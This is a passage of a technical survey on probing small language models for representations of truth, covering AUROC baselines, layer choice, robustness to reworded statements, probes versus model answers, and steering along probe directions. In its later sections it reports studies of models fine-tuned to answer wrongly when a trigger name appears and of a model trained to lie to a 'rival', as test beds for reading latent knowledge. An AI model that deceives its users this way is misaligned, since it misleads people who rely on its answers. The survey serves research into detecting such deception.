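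Without the full stop, the last token is the answer word, and the AUROC at layer 0 averaged 0.534 across six models, ranging from 0.480 to 0.549. This leak is small, and 0.534 for one model could be chance, because the AUROC of random scores has a standard error of about 0.026 with 250 pairs.

Probing at the answer word instead of the full stop has a larger effect on comparisons between models. At the answer word, the full linear probe's lead over the single direction nearly disappears, falling to zero in one model and below zero in another. A researcher who probed only there would conclude that every model represents truth along one direction, and would miss differences that appear at the full stop. The directions found at the two positions also differ, with a cosine of only 0.474 between them. Marks and Tegmark similarly noticed that, in their plots for the last word, statements sometimes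 clustered by that word, such as "China", whether or not they were true.

Because every statement ends with the same full stop, a probe on that token must score 0.5 at layer 0, and this score doesn't show what the probe detects in later layers. From the first layer on, attention can copy the identity of the answer word into the full stop's state, so a probe in the middle layers could still be detecting the word rather than whether the statement is true. To rule that out, researchers need a baseline that uses only the answer text, or a dataset in which each answer is equally often true and false.

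Vicidomini finds identical truth directions for 33 kinds of fact at layer 0, but this would happen with any model. The two sentences of every pair have the same state at that layer, so their difference is zero and the calculation returns the same arbitrary direction each time. The match therefore doesn't support Vicidomini's claim that the model's layers build the differences between the directions.

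### The best of many layers

Qwen2.5-1.5B has 29 hidden states at the full stop. Even if the labels were random, the best of them would probably score well above 0.5. With 45 pairs, random scores have a standard error of about 0.061, and the best of 29 independent attempts would average about 0.62. With 250 pairs, it would average about 0.55, so this problem is worst in small datasets.

Vicidomini's permutation test, which shuffles the labels within pairs and repeats the search over layers each time, measures the effect directly. If $A_b$ is the best score in shuffled run $b$, the p-value after $B$ runs is

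$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : A_b \geq A_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where $A_{\text{obs}}$ is the best score with the real labels. On the 45 pairs of common facts, the shuffled average of 0.588 (against 0.938 with the real labels) is below the 0.62 expected from independent attempts, presumably because neighbouring layers have similar states.

The search for the best layer needs to be repeated each time the labels are shuffled. If a researcher shuffled the labels only at the layer already chosen, the shuffled scores would average about 0.5, and a best-layer score of 0.6 would look more impressive than it is.

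None of the 200 shuffled runs reached the observed score, so $\hat{p}$ is 1/201, or about 0.005. Vicidomini reports the same value for CounterFact and for the mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, although the single direction scored only 0.638 on the mixture. This is the lowest value that 200 repetitions can give, so the matching values don't mean that the evidence is equally strong in all three cases. The test also shows only that the labels are related to the hidden states, so a direction that detected probable text would also pass it.

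### The wrong layer or token

A search over layers can inflate a score, but skipping the search can hide a signal. The best layer differs between models, and in some small models the score falls quickly after it. Vicidomini fitted the single direction again three layers after the best one and found a lower score in nine of ten models, with Gemma-2-2B the exception. These are five of the nine:

| Model | Best layer | Three layers later |
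|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.691 | 0.551 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.748 | 0.574 |
| Granite-3B | 0.682 | 0.570 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.793 | 0.712 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.831 | 0.793 |

A low probe score at one layer could easily mislead a researcher into concluding that a model doesn't encode truth. In Llama-3.2-1B, the score is much lower at layer 11 than at layer 8, but the information has not simply been lost. When Vicidomini switched off the MLPs in the three layers after layer 8, the score at layer 11 rose from 0.551 to 0.744, higher than at the best layer of the unmodified model. The MLPs probably add other, larger differences between the two sentences being compared, and the single-direction method picks up those instead. A full linear probe's score might fall much less between layers 8 and 11.

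The layer also affects what a probe detects. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Angelos Poulis and colleagues probed every layer of four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, including two small ones, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards, but its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. In the middle layers, it classified both kinds well.

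This change occurs because the balance between two directions shifts across layers. At layer 7, the polarity direction, along which truth changes sign under negation, accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variation, and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12 each accounted for about 0.33, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more. Lennart Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, where the two are about equal. Poulis and colleagues therefore think that the two-dimensional pattern Bürger's group described is a stage of processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth.

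The reversed sign in Qwen2.5-1.5B may be due to the layer tested rather than the model's size. Vicidomini chose layer 14 of 28 based on its score on affirmative statements, which gives no reason to prefer a layer where the general direction dominates. Poulis and colleagues report that probes transferred well among affirmative, negated and joined statements about cities in all four models, including the two small ones. Testing the affirmative direction at later layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B would help to settle whether the layer explains the reversal.

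Marks and Tegmark chose which token to probe using a method called patching. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two labeled examples, followed by "The city of Toronto is in Canada. This statement is:", and saved its hidden states. They then ran the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto" and swapped in one saved state at a time. If the swap made "TRUE" more likely relative to "FALSE", the model's answer depended on that state.

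Patching had an effect at three groups of states: those over the city's name, those over the end of the statement and its full stop, and those at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Marks and Tegmark probed the states at the full stop because they come after the whole statement but before the answer. In the largest model, whether the full stop collected this information depended more on the context. Patching may not help much with a 1B model, because it requires a model that can answer the question. Probing several tokens at every layer is safer.

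### Harder tasks and missing instructions

A probe can't detect the truth value of a statement if the model hasn't computed it. Poulis and colleagues varied how much computation this requires, using nine tasks about cities and arithmetic. The last column gives the share of variance in the hidden states that lies along the probe's direction at layer 25 of the 8B model.

| Task | Example | Variance along truth direction |
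|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 17.0% |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 13.6% |
| Two facts joined with "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | 29.3% |
| Counting, 2 cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 3.3% |
| Counting, 5 cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | 1.1% |
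| Two counts, 6 cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: … | 1.1% |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

The table shortens some of the examples. On the first four tasks, probes scored nearly perfectly in the early to middle layers. On arithmetic and on counting longer lists, probes could read truth only in much later layers, so probing at a layer chosen on simple facts would understate how well the model encodes truth on these tasks.

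Even at a late layer, a probe scored only 0.82 on counting among five cities, and one trained on two cities scored 0.57 on five. The score dropped as soon as the list had three cities, and adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the country instead of counting. Transfer to the harder tasks was poor in all four models.

The variance column shows that truth accounts for only 1% of the variance for sums with one operation, yet a trained linear probe separates correct from incorrect sums well. A plot of the largest differences, or any method that looks for the most prominent direction, could miss this separation completely.

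Poulis and colleagues chose cities for the factual tasks so that a lack of knowledge would not explain the differences between the tasks. They did not measure whether the models could count or do arithmetic when asked, so a low score may reflect a failure to compute the answer. They also note that the harder statements are longer. Vicidomini suggests checking a model's behaviour before probing it. When prompted with syllogisms about invented things ("a grok is heavier than a blarn"), Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote multiple-choice questions or code instead of drawing the conclusion. The check was informal and used only a few prompts, but it would make little sense to probe that model for the truth of such conclusions.

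Instructions in the prompt can also change a probe's score. Most studies show the model a bare statement, without asking it to assess whether the statement is true. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that asks "Is the following correct?", gives the statement and ends with "Answer:". In the 8B model, a probe trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly to simple facts when the prompts were bare statements, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with instructions. The AUROC of the probe trained on sums with one operation rose from 0.96 to 1.0.

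Extra words alone do not explain this improvement, because it did not appear with either of two control prompts, one with the meaningless opening "Green table running bright." and one asking the model to read the sentence. The question alone is also not enough, since without the closing "Answer:" the directions stayed close to those for bare statements.

Instructions mainly changed how well probes transferred. On some tasks, they made truth readable only at a later layer or lowered the best score on the task itself. In the Llama models, they helped probes trained on arithmetic classify simple facts, while in the Gemma models they mainly helped probes trained on counting. A test that gives a null result on bare statements is therefore worth repeating with a question, but both scores should be reported.

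### Unfamiliar wording

If a model has learned a fact, a probe should still be able to read its truth when the statement is reworded. Haller and colleagues tested this by altering statements in ways meant to preserve their meaning. Researchers usually test transfer by training a probe on normal statements and trying it on altered ones, so a failure could reflect a weakness in either the probe or the model. Haller and colleagues instead trained a new probe on each altered version and tested it on held-out statements altered in the same way. If this probe fails, the model's states for true and false altered statements are harder to separate.

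They used five kinds of alteration:

- one to five typos at random positions
- stray punctuation, from every 25 characters to every 5
- negation, which reverses the label
- unusual word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- machine translation into French or Spanish.

They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which reflects how poorly the model predicts a text's tokens on average. They checked this measure on OLMo 7B Instruct, whose training data is public. Versions with higher perplexity contained word sequences that were rarer in that data, with a correlation of −0.69. For each model and dataset, they fitted a straight line to the probe's AUROC against the average perplexity of each version. A steeper downward slope means the score falls faster as the text becomes less familiar.

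For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on True-False, the linear probe, the nonlinear probe and P(True), which uses the model's answers to a multiple-choice question, all started at 0.96 or higher and declined. The slopes were about −0.45 for both probes and −0.64 for P(True). Typos, stray punctuation and unusual word order lowered the nonlinear probe's score roughly in line with perplexity. Translation lowered the score more while barely changing perplexity, so perplexity doesn't capture everything that makes a text hard for the model.

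Negation changed neither the perplexity nor the two probes' scores, though P(True) did worse on negated statements. The two probes were trained on negated statements, so their unchanged scores suggest that earlier probes failed on statements with "not" because they transferred poorly to negation, rather than because the model lacked the information.

The table gives the nonlinear probe's slopes for the Llama models.

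| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.71 | −0.78 | −0.44 | −0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.75 | −0.73 | −1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

OpenBookQA consists of science questions that often need some reasoning. The slopes don't become consistently flatter from 3B to 8B, and the 70B model has the steepest slope on every dataset. The linear probe shows the same pattern. Haller and colleagues conclude that larger models may even have less robust representations. P(True), however, becomes slightly more robust with size.

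The steep slopes of the 70B model may come partly from the units. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardized, but a fully standardized slope in a regression with one predictor equals the correlation, which can't be below −1. The slopes look more like hundredths of AUROC lost per unit of perplexity. If typos and other changes reduce the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.65 in two models, but raise the average perplexity by 60 in one and by 20 in the other, the slopes are −0.5 and −1.5, although both models lost the same AUROC. Larger models usually assign lower perplexity to text, so their slopes could be steeper for this reason alone. It is safer to conclude that robustness did not improve with size than that it got worse. AUROCs for the same altered statements at each size would be better evidence for either conclusion.

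Haller and colleagues left the 1B model out of their comparison by size because its starting score of 0.59 could fall by at most 0.09 before reaching chance, compared with 0.44 for the 3B model. That score most likely comes from P(True), but the probes seem to have the same problem on OpenBookQA and MMLU, where both have much flatter slopes for the 1B model than for the 3B model. One remedy is to report the share of the above-chance score that is lost:

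$$\frac{A_0 - A}{A_0 - 0.5}$$

where $A_0$ is the original score and $A$ the score after the change. A fall from 0.94 to 0.72 and a fall from 0.59 to 0.545 both give one half. With a starting score of 0.59, though, a sampling error of 0.02 would already change the result by about a fifth.

Haller and colleagues argue that the declines show brittle knowledge and not just a lack of knowledge. They repeated the MMLU test using only the questions that the 8B model answered correctly in their original wording. The starting scores were higher, but the slopes were no flatter (−0.67 for the nonlinear probe, against −0.53 on the full set).

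Some of the decline may still have other causes. Five typos in a short sentence can make a name unrecognisable, and then even a person couldn't tell whether the sentence is true. The study also chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. If a model needs more layers to process garbled text, as it does to check arithmetic, truth might be readable in a later layer. Repeating the search over layers for each alteration would test this.

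A small model's low probe score on oddly worded or machine-translated statements is weak evidence that its size is the problem, since unfamiliar wording also lowers the scores of models with up to 70 billion parameters.

### Checking a null result on a 1-billion-parameter model

Suppose a researcher applies the single-direction method to Llama-3.2-1B at layer 11, using 250 pairs from CounterFact. The AUROC is 0.551, as in the table of layers above, and the researcher is about to report that the model doesn't encode truth. These checks should come first:

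1. **Sampling error.** With 250 pairs, the standard error is about 0.026, so the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.60. This doesn't exclude a weak signal. With 45 pairs, even a score of exactly 0.50 would be compatible with 0.62. If 0.551 were the best score from all 17 hidden states and not the score at one fixed layer, it would be about what chance produces, and a permutation test should confirm this.

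2. **A working pipeline.** The same code should succeed where others have succeeded, for example on Llama-3.2-3B, where the single direction scores 0.785. It should also find an easy property in the 1B model itself, such as whether a sentence contains "not". If either test fails, the fault is probably in the code or the fitting.

3. **Every layer and a suitable token.** Reading the full stop at layer 8 instead of layer 11 raises the score to 0.690.

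4. **A better probe.** A full linear probe at layer 8 scores 0.831, which ends the case for a null result on this model. If a linear probe had failed too, a nonlinear probe with a control task would be the next step.

5. **Facts that the model knows.** The researcher should measure this from the model's own completions. Vicidomini's "knowledge gate" instead keeps the kinds of fact on which the probe scores above 0.6. That would be circular here, because it would count any fact the probe can't read as unknown.

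6. **Consistent material.** The probe should be trained and tested on one kind of statement at a time. A score near 0 is a reversed sign and not a null result, and mixing affirmative with negated statements can cancel a signal that is clear in each group.

7. **Plain wording and a question.** The statements should be in ordinary language, without typos or tasks that the model can't do. The researcher should then repeat the test with an instruction to assess the statement, and search the layers again.

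We can estimate how much missing knowledge could lower the score. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the facts and a probe reads their truth perfectly, ranking known true statements above all the unknown ones and known false statements below them. If it ranks unknown statements at random among themselves, a true and a false statement can come out in the wrong order only when both are unknown, and then half the time:

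$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{(1-k)^2}{2}$$

Llama-3.2-1B completed 36% of the test facts correctly, which gives an estimated probe score of 0.80. For a score of 0.551, the model would have to know only 5% of the facts, so missing facts can't explain that score. The full probe scored 0.831, slightly above the estimate, as we would expect if the model knows more facts than it completes correctly.

If a model passed all seven checks and still scored at chance, "not encoded" would be a fair reading for the facts and positions tested, at least in any form these probes can read. OLMo-2-1B comes closest among Vicidomini's models. Its full probe scores 0.644 at the layer where the single direction works best, while its know-rate of 33% would allow about 0.78. But truth is still readable in OLMo-2-1B for some kinds of fact. When Vicidomini fitted a separate direction to each of 33 kinds, 13 scored above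 0.6, and with 60 pairs per kind, chance alone would produce only about one. Before calling truth absent for the other 20, a researcher would need to measure the know-rate for each and repeat the test with instructions.

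## Does a probe reveal knowledge that the model's answers do not show?

If a small model answers a question correctly, a probe that classifies the same fact correctly adds little, because a researcher could have asked the model. A probe reveals hidden knowledge only if it is more accurate than the model's answers. Researchers separately test whether the model uses what the probe found by changing the hidden state along the probe's direction and checking whether the answer changes, and a probe can pass either test without passing the other.

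### Asking the model instead

*Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) is an early comparison of probes with models' answers. In it, Liu, Casper and colleagues compared GPT2-XL, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, with GPT-J, which has 6 billion. They recorded which answer each model gave the higher probability, and separately trained a linear probe on the last layer to classify answers as correct or incorrect.

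| Questions | GPT2-XL, answer | GPT2-XL, probe | GPT-J, answer | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ (school science) | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK (factual claims) | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

The probe beats the models' answers in all six comparisons, but only the probe was trained on labeled examples. After Liu, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on true question–answer pairs, its answers beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ.

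When the probe and the model disagreed, usually at least one of them was unsure, and much of the probe's advantage came from its confidence better matching its accuracy. CREAK was the exception, with many cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. But a model can also score near 50% on a two-way choice by giving the same answer nearly every time, whatever it has computed.

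### A model that always answers yes

A later experiment on a model with 0.6 billion parameters found that a probe could largely distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones, although the model's answers did not. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 on the same trials, even though each test used a logical structure that the probe had not trained on.

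This looks like hidden knowledge, but most of it is visible in the model's output probabilities. The model chooses between the two answers according to the margin

$$m = \log P(\text{YES}) - \log P(\text{NO})$$

and answers YES whenever $m$ is above 0. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5.2 and 4.9, and two invalid ones have margins of 4.1 and 3.8. The model answers YES to all four, yet a threshold of 4.5 would separate them perfectly. In Qwen3-0.6B, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above 0, and the AUROC of the margin was 0.887.

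We can work out what a better threshold should achieve. If the margins of valid and invalid conclusions follow normal distributions with equal spread, the best possible accuracy in a balanced test is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.887 gives 80%. When Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold and tested it on new logical structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, so adjusting one number recovers about three quarters of its lead over the model's answers.

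Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. They moved the average margin to almost exactly 0 and raised accuracy to 81.4%, while the margin's AUROC barely changed (from 0.880 to 0.893 on the trials used). The examples mainly corrected the model's bias towards YES rather than teaching it logic. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's.

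The table shows how these results change with size. The model can write anything for a free answer but must choose YES or NO for a forced answer.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced answer, accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin with fitted threshold, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
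| Probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's lead over the margin falls from 0.076 in the smallest model to about 0.01 in the two larger ones. The probe therefore adds most in the smallest model, but even there the threshold is the larger problem. The 8B model's free answers are less accurate because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO.

The base version of Qwen3-0.6B is already biased towards YES, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above 0, so the bias doesn't come from training the model to please users. The size of the bias depends on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options in five models. In the 90 versions with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from 0, while the margin's AUROC varied much less.

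Meaningless answer labels caused a different failure. When the prompt asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The model evidently separated valid from invalid conclusions but attached the wrong letter to each, which changing the threshold on the margin cannot correct.

Difficulty answering with the letters "A" and "B" could explain the AUROC of 0.59 that Haller and colleagues reported for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, if that score came from P(True). P(True) increases with the margin between the two letters, so both measures have the same AUROC. A poor threshold can't explain the low score, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. Repeating the test with YES and NO would show whether the 1B model is really that bad at judging facts.

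### Plausible conclusions and a task without them

The probe's score of 0.964 partly reflects how plausible a conclusion sounds rather than whether it follows from the premises. Villuri and colleagues measured this with a candidate-only control, which keeps only the conclusion in each prompt. A probe trained on these prompts still reached 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the full prompts. It scored 0.933 on the negated conclusions, and 527 of the 600 invalid conclusions in the main test came from adding or removing a negation.

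The control did much worse when the invalid conclusion was an ordinary sentence with the same words in different roles, scoring 0.592 compared with 0.915 for the full probe. So Qwen3-0.6B does compare the conclusion with the premises, but most of the evidence comes from 46 sentences with swapped roles, a small part of the data.

Villuri and colleagues then built a task in which plausibility does not help. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model has to judge whether a statement about its final position is true. Every false position is the true end of another path of the same length, so true and false positions cannot be told apart without the moves. The candidate-only probe scored exactly 0.500.

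| Path | Margin, AUROC | Probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| 4–6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 |

Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to everything. On short paths, the probe's lead is 0.118, larger than on the logic task. This is the best evidence in this study that a small model computes something its output barely reflects. The amount is modest, though, since an AUROC of 0.704 corresponds to about 65% accuracy by the formula above.

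For long paths, the probe scored 0.581 on about 1,600 trials, which is more than five standard errors above chance, so Villuri and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that there is essentially nothing to find. The model might, for example, keep track of the last move or two, which would rule out some false positions. But a probe this weak has no practical use, and the comparison shows that training a probe doesn't produce a high score on every task.

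### What the text of an answer gives away

In these tests, the model judges a statement that someone else wrote. When a model writes its own answer, a detector can also use the text, where mistakes may be visible. Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves, and two stronger language models judged whether they were correct. For the 4B model under strict grading, a baseline using ten simple features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness, reached an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden-state probe. Adding the hidden states to the ten features gave no improvement.

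This is because these models mostly failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so a probe can score well by detecting unfinished sentences, which anyone can see in the text. The labels can create the same problem. When the researchers graded answers by matching keywords instead, the probe scored 0.856 and the text baseline 0.870, and the keyword labels depended partly on the surface of the answer.

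A stronger baseline combines everything available outside the hidden states. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, used the prompt, the answer's text and format, the token probabilities, and the agreement between repeated answers. Their measure is the improvement from adding hidden states $H$ to this combined baseline $S^*$:

$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \text{AUROC}(S^*)$$

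Researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither of which is small, on questions about computer security. In one task, the model had to give the catalogue number of an attack technique or a software weakness, and an error meant giving a number that doesn't exist. The other task was multiple choice.

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
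| Qwen, catalogue numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

Hidden states used alone score highest on catalogue numbers, but they also add least there. The number itself provides most of the information needed, and a classifier given only the number scores 0.983 for Qwen. However, the same numbers can appear in both the training and test data, so this classifier may have memorised which ones are false. Hidden states might add more for numbers that are not in the training data.

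The improvement on multiple choice is more convincing, though it depends on the baseline. Llama often explained its choice, and when Li and colleagues included the full explanation, the improvement fell from 0.060 to 0.039. When they removed the token probabilities and repeated answers, hidden states added more, but the combined detector was worse. A large improvement can therefore mean that the baseline is weak.

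### Models trained to give wrong answers

A harder test is to probe a model that, unlike those above, has been trained to give wrong answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made such models by fine-tuning them to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". For sums, Bob's error was to add one to the first digit of the result, so a model should reject "12 + 34 = 56" for Alice and accept it for Bob.

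The study is early, but it covers four models that are small by the definition used here. These are the research group EleutherAI's Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. The study also includes Pythia with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. With 12 datasets, these eight models gave 96 fine-tuned models.

Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes only on prompts with Alice, where the model's answers and the truth agree, and tested them on prompts with Bob. A probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would now follow Bob's error. To measure how far a probe followed the truth instead, they used the performance gap recovered,

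$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceil}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

where $A$ is the probe's AUROC against the correct labels. The ceiling is the score of a last-layer probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts, and the floor is that of one trained on Bob's labels in his own prompts.

The best method, logistic regression on pairs of prompts that end in opposite answers, recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The best probe scored 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75% of the gap. Ordinary logistic regression recovered 68%.

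These percentages are averages over all the models, so they don't describe the small ones. Mallen and colleagues find that recovery on the harder test rises with the capability of the base model, which suggests that probes work less well on the smallest Pythia models when the answers are wrong. A weaker model may compute the answer badly, represent it less consistently, or learn the difference between Alice and Bob less cleanly, and any of these could explain the rise.

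Ordinary logistic regression recovered 92% of the gap on the question whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere, where the name comes first. It recovered 76% for addition, where "Alice" or "Bob" comes after the sum. The later position might seem to make the test too easy, because the model has to process the sum before it reaches the name that determines which answer to give, but the hemisphere result shows that the probe can also work when the name comes first.

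Fine-tuning is a more serious limitation because it trained each model to give correct answers for Alice, which may have created or strengthened the representation of truth that the probes found. A small model that has never been trained to judge such statements may not have such a representation. The choice of layer also matters, because probes on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe had at least 95% of its best above-chance score.

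Repeating this experiment on Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, and scoring each model separately, would test whether the trend with model size holds in newer models. The experiment should also measure the margin. If the margin in Bob's prompts also ranked true statements above false ones, the probe would again have found information that was already in the output.

### Changing the hidden state

A probe that is more accurate than the model's answers doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe found. Activation patching, which Marks and Tegmark used to choose which token to probe, can't show this either. It swaps in a whole hidden state from another prompt, and that state encodes which city the statement names as well as whether the statement is true. Patching can therefore locate the relevant information without showing whether that information is the statement's truth.

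Shifting a state along a probe's direction is more specific. Marks and Tegmark scaled each shift so that, according to the probe, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. They call the share of the gap that a shift closes the normalised indirect effect. Let $D$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ in the model's answer, for true statements ($D_T$), false statements ($D_F$), and false statements after the shift ($D_F^*$). The effect is

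$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D_F^* - D_F}{D_T - D_F}$$

If $D_F$ is −0.4, $D_T$ is 0.6 and the shift raises the value for false statements to 0.1, the effect is 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5. The reverse test shifts true statements towards false. The table gives both effects in LLaMA-2 for statements about Spanish words.

| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
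|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Both number comparisons | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Both number comparisons | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

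The weakest effect, 0.07, belongs to the logistic regression probe trained on number comparisons, although that probe transferred very well to the Spanish statements.

The effect of model size depends on the probe. For statements about cities, as the model gets larger, the false-to-true effect rises from 0.13 to 0.55 with logistic regression but falls from 0.77 to 0.58 with difference of means. These results show no consistent trend that could be extrapolated to models with 1 or 2 billion parameters.

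### Why an accurate direction can have little effect

A model can hold the same information in two places and use only one. Suppose that true statements have the state (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1), and that later layers use only the first coordinate. A probe on the second coordinate classifies every statement correctly, but adding (0, 2) to the state of a false statement does not change the model's answer. Adding the difference of means, (2, 2), does change the answer because it also changes the first coordinate.

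The scaling of the shift also puts a tilted direction at a disadvantage. Let $\Delta$ be the difference of means, $w$ the probe's direction and $\varphi$ the angle between them. The shift that raises the probe's score by the right amount is

$$s = \frac{w \cdot \Delta}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

and it covers only a fraction $\cos^2\varphi$ of the distance between the two groups, measured along $\Delta$. At an angle of 60 degrees, this is a quarter. If the model responded in proportion to movement along $\Delta$ and to nothing else, the effects of 0.13 and 0.77 in the 13B model would imply an angle of about 66 degrees. Logistic regression can still classify well at such an angle, so its weak effect doesn't mean that the model ignores truth.

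Difference of means has the opposite weakness. It includes every feature whose average differs between true and false statements, so its effect can come from something other than truth, such as how probable the text is.

The result also depends on the model and the layer. *How Context Shapes Truth* reports that shifts along the difference of means switched the model's true-or-false label in almost all cases, except in Qwen. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports two early layers, one in a LLaMA model and one in a Gemma model, where shifting along the difference of means did not push the output in the intended direction.

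In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered the truth perfectly from a model trained to answer untruthfully to a "rival". Small shifts along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials, so their effect on the rate of truthful answers is at most about 0.3 percentage points. However, the model favored untruthful answers so strongly that the shifts could have changed its probabilities without changing any answer.

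### Interventions on small models

The results from Mallen and colleagues include interventions on the small Pythia models. They reflected each hidden state about the average state $\mu$ along a probe's direction $w$, scaled to length 1:

$$h' = h - 2\,\big(w \cdot (h-\mu)\big)\,w$$

Reflection turns a state on the true side into one equally far on the false side. Across models and datasets, the difference-of-means direction affected the answers much more than the logistic regression direction. In early layers, reflecting along any of the directions could make the model answer at random, probably because the reflected states were unlike anything that later layers normally receive. Such damage is easy to mistake for evidence that the model uses truth.

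*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports that adding a truth direction changed the output less often in larger models of the same family. The output changed on 60% of prompts in Pythia-410M, 30% in Pythia-1B and 20% in Pythia-2.8B. The paper treats the unchanged outputs as ones that needed no correction. But a changed output is not necessarily truer. One steered output describes the Antarctic as "a paradise for penguins", which is hard to classify as true or false.

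Small models may also be easier to disturb in any direction. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used probes that predict a model's final answer before it writes out its reasoning, and compared the probe directions with arbitrary directions at right angles to them. The probe directions always had more effect, but the arbitrary directions also changed a considerable share of answers, though they had less effect in the larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. We would expect the fall from 60% to 20% in Pythia from this general sensitivity alone, so it can't show that the smallest model depends most on truth.

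*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) includes useful controls in its test of Qwen2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Going from the strongest negative to the strongest positive shift along a learned direction raised the share of correct answers by 9.1 percentage points. A random direction changed it by −0.8 points and a direction at right angles to the learned one by −0.3, neither of which differs reliably from zero. The scoring was crude, since an answer counted as correct if it shared more words with the right answers than with the wrong ones.

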